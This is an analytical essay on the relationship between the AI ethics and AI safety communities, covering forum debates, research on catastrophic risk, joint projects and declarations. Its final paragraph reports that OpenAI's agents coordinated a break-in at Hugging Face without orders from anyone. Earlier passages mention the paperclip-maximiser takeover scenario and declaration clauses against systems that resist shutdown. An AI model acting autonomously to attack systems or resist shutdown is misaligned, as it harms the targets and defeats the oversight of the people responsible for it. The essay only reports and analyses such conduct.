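Safety advocates have discussed how to approach ethics scholars on public forums. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how to deal with growing hostility from what the writer called the "AI 4 social justice community", including Gebru and Mitchell. The writer thought these people should be natural allies, and said Gebru and Mitchell deserved as much support as possible because their dismissal from Google showed the danger of letting a few firms hold unaccountable power. An ethics scholar could give the same reason. But the writer doubted that anyone could have a productive disagreement with Gebru and suggested replying to critical posts mostly for the benefit of other readers, which treats her less as a possible partner than as a way to reach her audience.

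The replies to *We are fighting a shared battle* (Deogin, 2023) raise a different problem. Gideon Futerman, the geoengineering researcher who proposed the political coalition against AI companies, wrote the piece under the name Deogin. Mathers objected that it matters a great deal whether AI systems are only stochastic parrots. If they are, he argued, the expected harm is much smaller, and the benefits of commercial AI could outweigh it, just as wind farms can be worth having even though they harm wildlife. Futerman answered that he was addressing people who already thought the current path too risky, whatever their reason.

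Mathers's objection is reasonable, and he made it openly, but it shows how such a coalition could break up. An advocate who stopped believing in existential risk might also stop wanting to restrain the companies, while their products continued to discriminate. Futerman described the urgency of existential harms as a potentially "very useful" political tool for fighting the companies. He was recommending fear of extinction as a way to achieve a goal that ethics scholars already had.

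The frankest example came in September 2023, after Politico criticised effective altruists' influence on British AI policy. In Herbert's thread, a user called joshcmorrison advised effective altruists in AI to "make nice with the AI ethics crowd" by helping to accomplish its goals. He called ethics scholars' concerns "useful angles of attack into the broader AI safety problem" and warned that a policy that neglected people's present needs would lose influence. He added that telling people they are right is "usually fairly ingratiating".

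Mathers replied that people should say so when they agree, even if it serves no strategic purpose. ÓhÉigeartaigh, posting as Sean_o_h, recommended working together on outside oversight of big technology companies, and listed joint research by people from the two communities. He also said that a few hardcore safety people would always regard work on justice and bias as a trivial waste of time. The participants had different motives, and some objected to the strategic one.

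In another discussion, a forum user regretted that effective altruists had not supported Gebru when she lost her job at Google. The user said that supporting her would have been a "super low-cost" way to show solidarity and might have kept her from joining forces with Torres. Someone else asked whether the aim of spending money on short-term harms would be to buy sympathy and later pass regulations together.

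Similar reasoning appears outside the forums, though in politer terms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda, presents current safety and ethics problems as "analogues" of existential ones that could lead to fruitful collaborations. It admits to neglecting many other social issues. In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that public worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance might be "the gateway that gets x-risk on the table". According to the article, safety advocates had previously feared that such worries would push existential risk out of legislation.

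These are all individual writers' opinions. An organisation's policy would appear in its grant criteria, campaign plans or instructions to staff, not in forum comments. Herbert, who works for the movement's Dutch branch, wrote during a later dispute that forum users are only a subset of the community. The comments show that some advocates have thought about ethics scholars in the way critics suspect, but they don't show how many do or whether any safety group has acted on such views.

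Safety advocates' attitudes may also be changing. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum contributor writes that they are increasingly concerned about social problems they "traditionally ignored or downplayed". They may have learned from ethics scholars or noticed what voters care about, and we can't tell which from their speeches, which would be the same in either case.

### How the community produces its ideas

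A study of the AI safety community gives some reason to take its forums seriously. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024, *First Monday*) asked how people in AI safety develop and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational practices. They examined these practices in web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

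Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, now form one "epistemic community", a group of people who share both values and methods of producing knowledge. Building the community and producing research reinforce each other. Forums and career advice bring in new members, some of whom write research that other members discuss on the forums. Members also take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which spreads their ideas well beyond the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also found that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy, and that the community risks becoming an intellectual monoculture.

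The paper opens with an imaginary student interested in the ethical consequences of technology. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. Nobody in the story deceives her or pretends to care about bias. Her broad interest in ethics becomes an interest in the risks her new colleagues discuss. This suggests a weakness in the charge as critics usually put it. A community could neglect present harms even if every member cared about them, because its jobs, prizes and reputations mostly go to people who work on something else.

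The study does not establish that safety advocates' concern for present harms is insincere. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and did not examine ethics scholars in the same depth, so readers cannot tell whether that field depends any less on reputation and personal ties. The special issue also criticized the AI industry's power, and Ahmed discussed the issue alongside Torres, another contributor, in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

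### Telling a sincere offer from an instrumental one

Ethics scholars can't observe an advocate's motives directly, but they can look at what a safety group does when caring about present harms means giving up something else it wants.

She could start with spending. A group that values work on present harms for its own sake should be willing to fund some of it without getting publicity, allies or lessons about superintelligence in return, and to continue after a joint campaign has ended. One small grant from a rich funder proves little, since it may only be meant to win goodwill. Refusing to fund the work doesn't prove much either, since a cancer charity can fund no research on heart disease without being indifferent to heart patients. In one forum discussion, a participant argued that effective altruists would first have to show that money for AI's short-term harms did more good than money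 for other causes, such as global health. A donor who buys malaria nets instead may care a great deal about people alive today. The test works best on groups that have publicly promised to address both kinds of harm.

Credit for earlier work is easier to fake because it is easier to give. The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" but did not win over its authors. Futerman gave more substantial credit by building a political strategy on ethics scholars' analysis. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be a safety group that let ethics scholars help choose its research questions, or defended them when they were in trouble. One forum user checked a list of Gebru's supporters after she left Google and found no big names from effective altruism. That is one person's reading of one list, but this kind of support is worth checking for. Joint papers would be another sign. *Mind the Gap! Pathways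 Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports few of them, but that may only mean that many researchers have never met anyone from the other field.

The most informative test of this charge is what advocates do when the two agendas conflict. They conflict over open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Outside researchers can examine such a model for bias without the developer's permission, and a small hospital or a speaker of a neglected language can adapt it. But anyone can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In Herbert's thread, ÓhÉigeartaigh listed possible restrictions on open-sourcing among the policies that concern about existential risk was encouraging. Futerman warned that enthusiasts who wanted to release everything threatened both communities.

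Views on open release do not always follow the divide between ethics and safety. An ethics scholar may oppose it because people use open models to make sexual images of classmates, and a safety researcher may want open weights to study how models work. But suppose a bill bans open release of models above a certain size, and its main effect is to protect three large companies from competition. A safety advocate who had offered common cause against those companies need not oppose the bill, but she should at least admit this harm and try to reduce it, for example by limiting the ban to models that have failed a test for dangerous capabilities, or by giving outside researchers a legal right to examine closed ones. If she supports the ban and never mentions the companies again, her offer was probably instrumental.

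The concentration of AI development in a few firms is a harder case because it can look like an advantage to safety advocates. A regulator can inspect five laboratories more easily than five hundred, and five can more easily agree to slow down. Futerman wrote in a reply that some approaches to governing very powerful AI amount to trusting one actor to develop it and not misuse it. An ethics scholar sees the same few firms setting data workers' pay and deciding whose complaints get answered.

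Some effective altruists now treat concentrated power as a danger in its own right. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for the movement's Meta Coordination Forum, lists "human power concentration" among the neglected problems the movement should take up. This gives the two groups more in common, but a person can fear that somebody will one day use AI to seize a country and still not mind a few firms dominating the market today. A competition authority could reveal the difference by proposing to break up a leading company that safety advocates regard as careful. Advocates who supported the proposal, or suggested another real limit on the company's power, would give strong evidence that they also care about the concentration of power today.

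### Mixed motives between unequal partners

Safety advocates can reply that coalitions have always rested on mixed motives. Many Tory landowners who voted for Britain's Ten Hours Act in 1847 resented the manufacturers, who had just helped to abolish the landowners' protection against foreign grain. The Act still shortened the working day for women and young people in the textile mills. One forum user made the same point with the example of a council on which 30% of members worry about near-term harms from AI and 30% about existential risk. Neither group can pass a bill alone, but together they have 60% of the votes and can pass one that addresses both concerns.

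This is a good answer to anyone who demands pure motives, but the example works because the two groups are equally strong and need each other. Suppose the group worried about existential risk has much more money, as safety funders do, and spends it on winning over other members until it has 51% of the votes. It can then delete the clauses on bias and pass the rest. Its partners still have their 30%, but they have perhaps spent a year defending a bill that no longer contains anything they wanted. The richer group's motives, which hardly mattered while it needed those votes, now matter a great deal.

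Safety groups that want votes, however, may need ethics scholars for longer than one would expect from their budgets. Transformer reports that a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most, while jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank fairly high among the public's worries about AI.

An ethics scholar can also ask for terms that make her rely less on her allies' motives. She could insist on a single bill containing both sets of measures, and ask each side to commit publicly to opposing it if the other's clauses are removed. She could ask for research money in advance, through a body the safety group does not control, and keep the right to criticise her partners in public. If a safety group refused all of this, she would have good reason to decline the alliance, however sincerely its members cared about bias.

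## Scholars who reciprocated

Several of the scholars who reciprocated had already worked with both communities, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that the quarrel can end than Gebru or Bender changing their minds would be.

### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University has developed the fullest theory of how AI ethics and AI safety fit together. She came to it mostly from ethics, having published at FAccT and AIES and helped write a 2021 survey of the ethical and social harms of language models, though she also writes about catastrophic risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

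On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden event that kills everyone or does damage from which humanity cannot recover. In the standard example, Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material, the machine takes over factories and power grids and kills them. Harms such as biased hiring software do not contribute to this outcome.

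On the *accumulative* hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions, none of which would be existential on its own. Roughly, the process runs like this:

1. Many AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society. Fake videos leave voters unsure what to believe, for instance, or automated trading makes a market less stable.
2. The damage spreads, because the economy, politics and the armed forces depend on one another.
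3. Some of the damage feeds on itself. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.
4. Institutions gradually lose the ability to recover from each new problem.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and people can hardly tell genuine documents from forgeries. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

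This erosion could matter even if it never starts a catastrophe by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of a shock as large as that cyberattack, and that a healthy society fails to recover from one such shock in a thousand. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then 1 in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001). If weaker institutions raise the failure rate to one in twenty, the risk becomes 1 in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05), which is fifty times higher, even though shocks are no more common. Preventing half the shocks would reduce it only to 1 in 4,000, whereas repairing the institutions would bring it back to 1 in 100,000. The theory depends on whether present harms weaken institutions that much.

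Some critics of the extinction statement had said something similar. Ryan Calo, a law professor, responded that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating trends such as inequality and the exploitation of natural resources. He meant this as a reason to focus on present harms, but it also summarizes the accumulative hypothesis quite well.

### What the theory joins and what it leaves out

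Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview that his concerns were different from Gebru's and that hers were not as "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the two are harder to separate, because the harms Gebru studies may be early steps towards the outcome Hinton fears. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligence might fail. An ethics scholar can accept this without believing that anyone will build a superintelligence.

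However, the theory includes only some present harms. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and she chose those that could affect whole systems. The Dutch benefits scandal would probably qualify, since tens of thousands of families had reason to stop trusting their government. The case of Robert Williams is harder to include. Detroit police wrongly arrested him in 2020 after a facial recognition program matched him to a shoplifter, and this was an injustice whether or not it weakened American institutions. A safety advocate who adopted the theory and still ranked problems by existential risk would care about the arrest only because it added slightly to public distrust. The theory therefore doesn't answer the old charge of treating present harms as a means. Kasirzadeh never says that present harms matter only because they add to existential risk, but an ethics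 scholar who wants them to count for their own sake needs a separate argument.

The theory also changes what many safety researchers mean by an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, describes it as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in sum. Her change seems reasonable because existential risk is usually defined by how much humanity loses and whether it can recover, not by how quickly the loss happens. A permanent collapse over thirty years would hardly be better for a society's members than a sudden one.

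It is much harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread around the world, but most of those economies recovered within a few years. Recovery might take much longer if every country collapsed at once, because nobody outside would be left to help, but it would take a further argument to show that recovery would never come.

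Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity makes the theory more realistic than the paperclip story and gives governments a reason to monitor for warning signs. But she acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to identify the thresholds at which damage becomes critical, or how to estimate the probability of collapse. Without a threshold, a campaigner can call almost any harm a step towards catastrophe, and a minister cannot check the claim. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence are hardly more reliable, which may be why she claims only that there is no inherent reason to think her hypothesis less plausible.

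The two hypotheses also call for different kinds of regulation:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| How it spreads | Through almost every part of society | Through particular connected parts |
| How it develops | Fast, with nothing to check it | Gradually, until a shock brings collapse |
| Kasirzadeh's proposed response | Central control of advanced AI, like nuclear non-proliferation | Regulators in each sector who share data, like those who watch for financial crises |

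Kasirzadeh argues that governments should do both, and she thinks some research methods can serve both purposes. For example, researchers first wanted interpretable models to explain decisions about people, and safety researchers now examine the inner workings of large models for signs of danger. But someone who investigates welfare software and someone who studies how a model might deceive its supervisors would still do mostly different work. Her theory therefore connects the two fields where harms build up across institutions, which is a substantial area, but it doesn't cover much of the other work in each field.

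### One method for two kinds of risk

Sætra and Danaher, who both came from the ethics of technology, tried to join the two groups through a method rather than a theory of catastrophe. In 2023 they argued that both groups should borrow from ordinary risk management, where managers routinely deal with very different risks at once. The Institute of Risk Management defines risk as the combination of the probability of an event and its consequences, and managers often plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

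Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate human extinction through runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely high in likelihood and lower in impact. Neither rating eliminates the other risk. They imagine a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a carbon-intensive business can survive. Competent managers would work on both problems, and nobody would accuse the second executive of distracting from spills.

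The proposal adds two principles, that managers should make each response proportionate to the risk and that their responses should fit together. A company may tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, so somebody could list extinction as a risk and decide to do nothing about it for now. This makes the proposal easier to accept than most, because a sceptic only has to discuss extinction, not agree to spend anything on preventing it.

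The comparison with a company is weaker than it looks, because the two executives share an employer, a budget and a board that can settle their dispute, while ethics scholars and safety advocates have none of these. The two groups also disagree about the probabilities, so they would put extinction in different squares. A grid that lists each risk separately also cannot show how one harm makes another worse, which is Kasirzadeh's greatest worry, although the principle that responses should fit together is a step toward accounting for this.

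Sætra and Danaher knew that some scholars would reject the method. Those scholars think it is political to measure risks as if they were objective facts, since choosing which risks to measure favours some people over others. Bender had said that people who fear extinction were "not natural allies" of those who study real harms, and had called them "johnny-come-latelys". Sætra and Danaher asked people to separate the question of how large a risk is from the question of what political effect talking about it has. They did not expect Bender to fill in a grid with them, but she could answer that extinction is very unlikely and that talking about it helps companies. A safety advocate could then dispute the first claim while conceding the second.

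### Agreeing in public

Bristow and colleagues present that concession as a possible condition of working together. They report that some ethics scholars want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Such talk can help a company recruit staff, for example, and argue for rules that burden its smaller competitors. Safety advocates could admit this without believing any less in the danger, so the condition is easy to meet.

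Thorin Bristow is an independent researcher, and Diana Acosta-Navas is at Loyola University Chicago. Luke Thorburn was at King's College London, where a doctoral centre for safe and trusted AI supported him. The three thank advisers who identified with ethics, alignment, both or neither, but they don't name them and withhold some references because the subject is so sensitive.

They mainly argue that there are more than two camps. They mention security professionals, open-source developers, people in poorer countries and enthusiasts who want to speed AI up, and they list questions on which opinions do not follow the usual division, such as whether open models are dangerous or whether AI companies have too much power. These exceptions matter because opponents can easily stereotype a person whose opinion on one question predicts her opinion on all the others, a pattern political scientists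 call *sorting*. When opinions are mixed, more people agree with the other side about something and can explain that view to their own side.

They therefore recommend institutions with separate departments for different risks, broad collaborations, public involvement in decisions, and tests of disputed factual claims, such as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines. Their most distinctive recommendation is to "be a surprising validator", which means saying so in public when one agrees with the other side or disagrees with one's own. An ethics scholar might say that some of the recent progress in AI is real. A safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss algorithmic discrimination, or ask them to stop quoting personal probabilities of doom.

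This could work because listeners give more weight to a statement the speaker had no obvious reason to make. It may also help people who privately agree with the other side but keep quiet because each thinks nobody else does. For example, a graduate student in a fairness group who worries about loss of control may speak up once a professor has.

The evidence that this would help in AI is thin, since the three rely on research about other conflicts. The reply to the pause letter suggests that it may not be enough. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," publicly agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, as the three advise, and the quarrel continued. A scholar may also fear that safety advocates will quote her one sentence of agreement and leave out the rest.

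Bristow and colleagues answer the argument from ideology with a distinction they take from Rawls. People can share a general *concept*, such as justice, while holding different *conceptions* of what it requires. In the same way, a scholar can reject a conception of AI safety in which artificial general intelligence is humanity's destiny and still want AI to be safe. She could then use a safety researcher's method for testing a model without having to trust him or accept his view of the future. Some ethics scholars reject the idea of bridging the divide altogether. Bristow and colleagues believe these critics are a minority but offer no count.

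### A joint project at Cambridge

Haydn Belfield and Kerry McInerney put similar ideas into practice by running a project together on how AI affects international relations, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes in *Global Politics of AI*. McInerney comes from the ethics side. According to the centre's *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*, she studies race, gender and political violence and is a research fellow at AI Now. Belfield belongs to a programme on the future of AI that the centre runs with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Cambridge says the programme tries to understand which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, which places him closer to the safety side.

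Belfield and McInerney chose a subject that both communities have reason to study, the language of an "AI arms race". Safety researchers may worry that countries which believe they are in a race will skip tests, while ethics scholars may worry that governments will use the race to excuse surveillance or to portray foreigners as enemies. Belfield and McInerney want to defuse such language, and in their project they ask what international agreements could reduce competition between states. They also ask how colonial history still shapes the industry's use of labour and natural resources, and how surveillance and border-control technology moves between countries.

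These last questions are a good sign, because they were not included to serve a theory about superintelligence. The project belongs to the centre's programmes on justice and on the future of AI, and Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funds the larger scheme that includes it. McInerney therefore did not have to join a safety group or take its money.

But Cambridge was an unusually easy place to do this. ÓhÉigeartaigh leads Belfield's programme. He and Cave had called for such exchanges in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, and the university has since brought their two research centres and a third into one institute. In 2023 ÓhÉigeartaigh cited the project as an example of cooperation between the communities. Another effective altruist called it "extremely promising" but could find few others like it. The project shows that colleagues who already share an employer can work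 together, but it is much weaker evidence that people who have spent years attacking one another online can do the same.

### An association for safe and ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the largest attempt to put both communities in one organisation. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that belongs to the association, traces it to the period after the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members. It wants to develop the technical basis for provably safe and ethical AI, and to see enforceable rules replace industry self-regulation.

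Safety advocates started the initiative, but its committee is mixed. According to doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, it includes Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who are closely associated with warnings about existential risk. It also includes Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, and Alondra Nelson, who has criticised narrowly technical approaches to safety. Other members come from Microsoft and IBM, which may trouble scholars who want independence from the companies they study.

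The association held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. It was free, but people had to apply for an invitation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. CDAC Network counts thousands of participants, presumably including people who followed online. Hinton gave his keynote remotely, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, which Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) describes as setting out priorities just before the Paris AI summit.

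More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The programme included a panel with presentations on two indices, one of AI and human rights and the other of AI and democratic values, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford has become an affiliate of the association. The association's output so far is mostly organisational: two conferences, the call to action, a network of affiliates and a council that develops its policies. Ethics and safety researchers can speak at the same conference without influencing each other's work, so joint research or a specific law that both groups helped to draft would be better evidence of success.

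Margaret Mitchell is the most interesting member of the council because she co-wrote the reply that rejected the pause letter and, unlike Belfield and Kasirzadeh, did not already hold a position between the two communities. She now serves on the association's community committee with Sasha Luccioni, her colleague at Hugging Face, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Her membership shows that a scholar can refuse one offer and accept another. It does not mean she has changed her mind about extinction, as she may simply think the association can do useful work.

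Critics who distrust safety money will notice that the Future of Life Institute funds the association. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) announces $1.85 million for general support, and another of its pages, from July 2026, announces a further $1.95 million. The total of $3.8 million is almost four times what AI Now and DAIR together received from Humanity AI's first awards, and it comes from the organisation behind the letter that Mitchell rejected. The association can spend general support as it likes. Still, Tegmark co-founded the institute and sits on the association's steering committee, and the association may hesitate to criticise its donor if it hopes for a third grant.

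Engineers such as Dobbe would probably also object to the association's mission, which the institute says is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". A mathematical proof can guarantee that a program meets a specification, but not that a hospital has enough nurses on the night shift. The association's working group on people's right to know when AI shapes decisions about them is closer to the engineers' approach, since it deals with the circumstances in which AI is used. Its chair, Helen McElhinney, runs CDAC Network and so comes from humanitarian work rather than from AI ethics or AI safety.

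## Scholars who cooperate at a distance

Some ethics scholars do not want the shared identity with safety advocates that comes with joining an association for safe and ethical AI, but they can still support particular measures. A scholar who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can back a law that requires an off-switch on powerful AI systems, for the same reason that factory presses have emergency stops. If the law would be worth having even if safety advocates were wrong about the future, she can join them in what Stix and Maas called an incompletely theorized agreement.

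### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The largest attempt at such an agreement came from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) that the participants, who included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive campaigners, did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They agreed on a list of principles, and at least 94% of those present approved each one. The institute published the list as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March.

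The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry, although Altman, Musk and Hassabis had supported an earlier set of principles it produced in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate any meeting they attend. Excluding the industry avoided one common objection to the extinction statement, which the heads of three AI companies had signed.

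The Declaration has 33 clauses. The table sorts them by what a supporter has to believe about the future, though a few placements are debatable.

| What a supporter has to believe | Clauses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Far more powerful AI is a serious possibility | 3 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public wants it; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown; no irreversible limits on humanity's options |
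| Nothing about superintelligence, though fear of losing control is an extra reason | 5 | Off-switches; human power to override AI systems; independent review of highly autonomous systems |
| Nothing about superintelligence | 25 | No monopolies; tests of chatbots for suicide risk; labels on AI-generated content; rights over personal data; legal liability for developers |

So a complete sceptic about existential risk could accept about nine-tenths of the text. She would find the clause on superintelligence the hardest to accept. It closely follows a statement the institute had organised five months earlier, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). She might reason that banning something impossible does no harm. But if she thinks that talk of superintelligence helps companies sell their products, she would be adding to that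 talk by signing, even if the ban never applied to anything.

The Declaration's omissions are a more surprising problem. None of its 33 clauses mentions discrimination, the subject on which AI ethics built much of its reputation, and none specifically addresses facial recognition, the pay of data workers or the energy that large models use. A woman whom hiring software rejected because of her race might get some help from the clauses on liability, and from one requiring that people can find out why a system caused harm. But the clause on liberty, where one might expect protection against discrimination, covers speech, religion and association. A coalition that ranged from progressive Democrats to Steve Bannon may have found it hard to agree on a sentence about race, though Nguyen's account of the meeting does not say whether anyone proposed one.

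### Who signed it, and why

Few of the best-known fairness and accountability scholars are on the public list of signatories. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell, Buolamwini and Raji are absent, as are AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list does include some people and groups with similar concerns, such as TechEquity, the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which Marc Rotenberg founded to work on AI and human rights.

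Absence from the list of signatories does not amount to a refusal. The Future of Life Institute's page for the New Orleans meeting lists staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as participants, and neither organisation is among the signatories. But also missing are three other participants named on the page: two researchers from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who studies the future of advanced AI. An organisation may need its board's permission to sign, or may dislike a single clause. Krystal Jackson, who took part as research director of Black in AI Safety and Ethics, signed as an individual under a different title.

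Meredith Whittaker's signature attracted the most notice among people who follow this quarrel. She co-founded the AI Now Institute and is now president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging app. According to the institute, she mocked the extinction statement in 2023 as technology leaders overpromising their product. Three years later, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn named her among the Declaration's endorsers.

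Neither Dawn nor Nguyen gives Whittaker's reason, but the two positions are easy to reconcile. The extinction statement was a single sentence, and the people selling the technology signed it. The Declaration came from a meeting that excluded them, and most of it concerns their power and their use of people's data. EPIC's *Meredith Whittaker* credits her research with drawing attention to the surveillance and the concentration of resources behind modern AI, and several of the Declaration's clauses cover the same subjects. This explanation is an inference from her career. She may also have become more worried about superintelligence, and her signature alone can't show whether she did.

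A signature doesn't necessarily mean agreement with every clause. The version of the Declaration on the Future of Life Institute's own site has a preamble that the institute alone signed, followed by a line saying that signatories agree "with the spirit" of the principles. The website that collects endorsements prints the preamble and the principles without that line, so visitors could easily think Whittaker had endorsed all of it. The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes people's control over their data, guarded against this better by adding a note in which it supported the Declaration's vision but warned that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work. An ethics group could have recorded its doubts about superintelligence in the same way.

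Other signatories did explain their reasons to Nguyen. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft the text and found that the institute's views resembled her union's rules for AI in schools. She reasoned mainly about votes, saying that her union could press for child safety alone but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some of their own political allies asked for the same thing. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America spoke about mental health, the distribution of wealth and an existential threat that he thought executives no longer took seriously. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people of any party would oppose.

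None of these three is an ethics scholar. They show how a person can join for her own reasons, but a fairness researcher, unlike them, would have to weigh the absence of her subject from the text.

### An agreement that records the disputes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found a way to cooperate that makes misunderstanding much less likely. They were already known for *AI Snake Oil*, a project about the present and near-term effects of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they rejected the idea of AI as something like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but spread gradually. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

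The scenario "AI 2027", published in the same month, April 2025, predicts almost the opposite. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, which would make any estimate of its limits irrelevant. In a guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor devote a section to explaining why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

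In July 2025 members of both groups attended a two-day workshop and tried to identify strong disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise they could not find any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who also attended, drafted a list of what they had in common, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Several of its eleven points refer to "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

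| Agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI | The "AI 2027" side thinks the change may begin somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | Whether a laboratory can build it, or whether it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real jobs |
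| In 2029 AI may still fail at booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Whether such flaws will last about five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so it must not be the only defence | Whether other controls would still work on strong AGI |
| AI must not control critical systems | The "AI 2027" side might allow it later, after rigorous checks |
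| Developers need transparency rules and independent audits; whistleblowers and outside researchers need protection | Nothing recorded |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Nothing recorded |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing recorded |
| A secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause such a jump |

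The three proposals with no recorded dispute include independent audits, which many ethics scholars also want. Much of the agreement is temporary, however. The "AI 2027" authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median estimates for strong AGI, and they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If they are right, the two sides may disagree about almost everything within a few years, though the agreement could last for decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

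Events since then have tested some of the shared predictions. Both sides expected AI to master a set of benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, possibly by 2027 or 2028. The best model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. This seems to support the prediction, but it cannot show which side understands AI better, because both made it. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their prediction that AI would mostly remain a tool, unable to work on its own for long, until strong AGI arrived, because OpenAI's agents coordinated that attack without orders from anyone. The break-in does support their warning that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, and their demand that news of safety incidents reach the public quickly.

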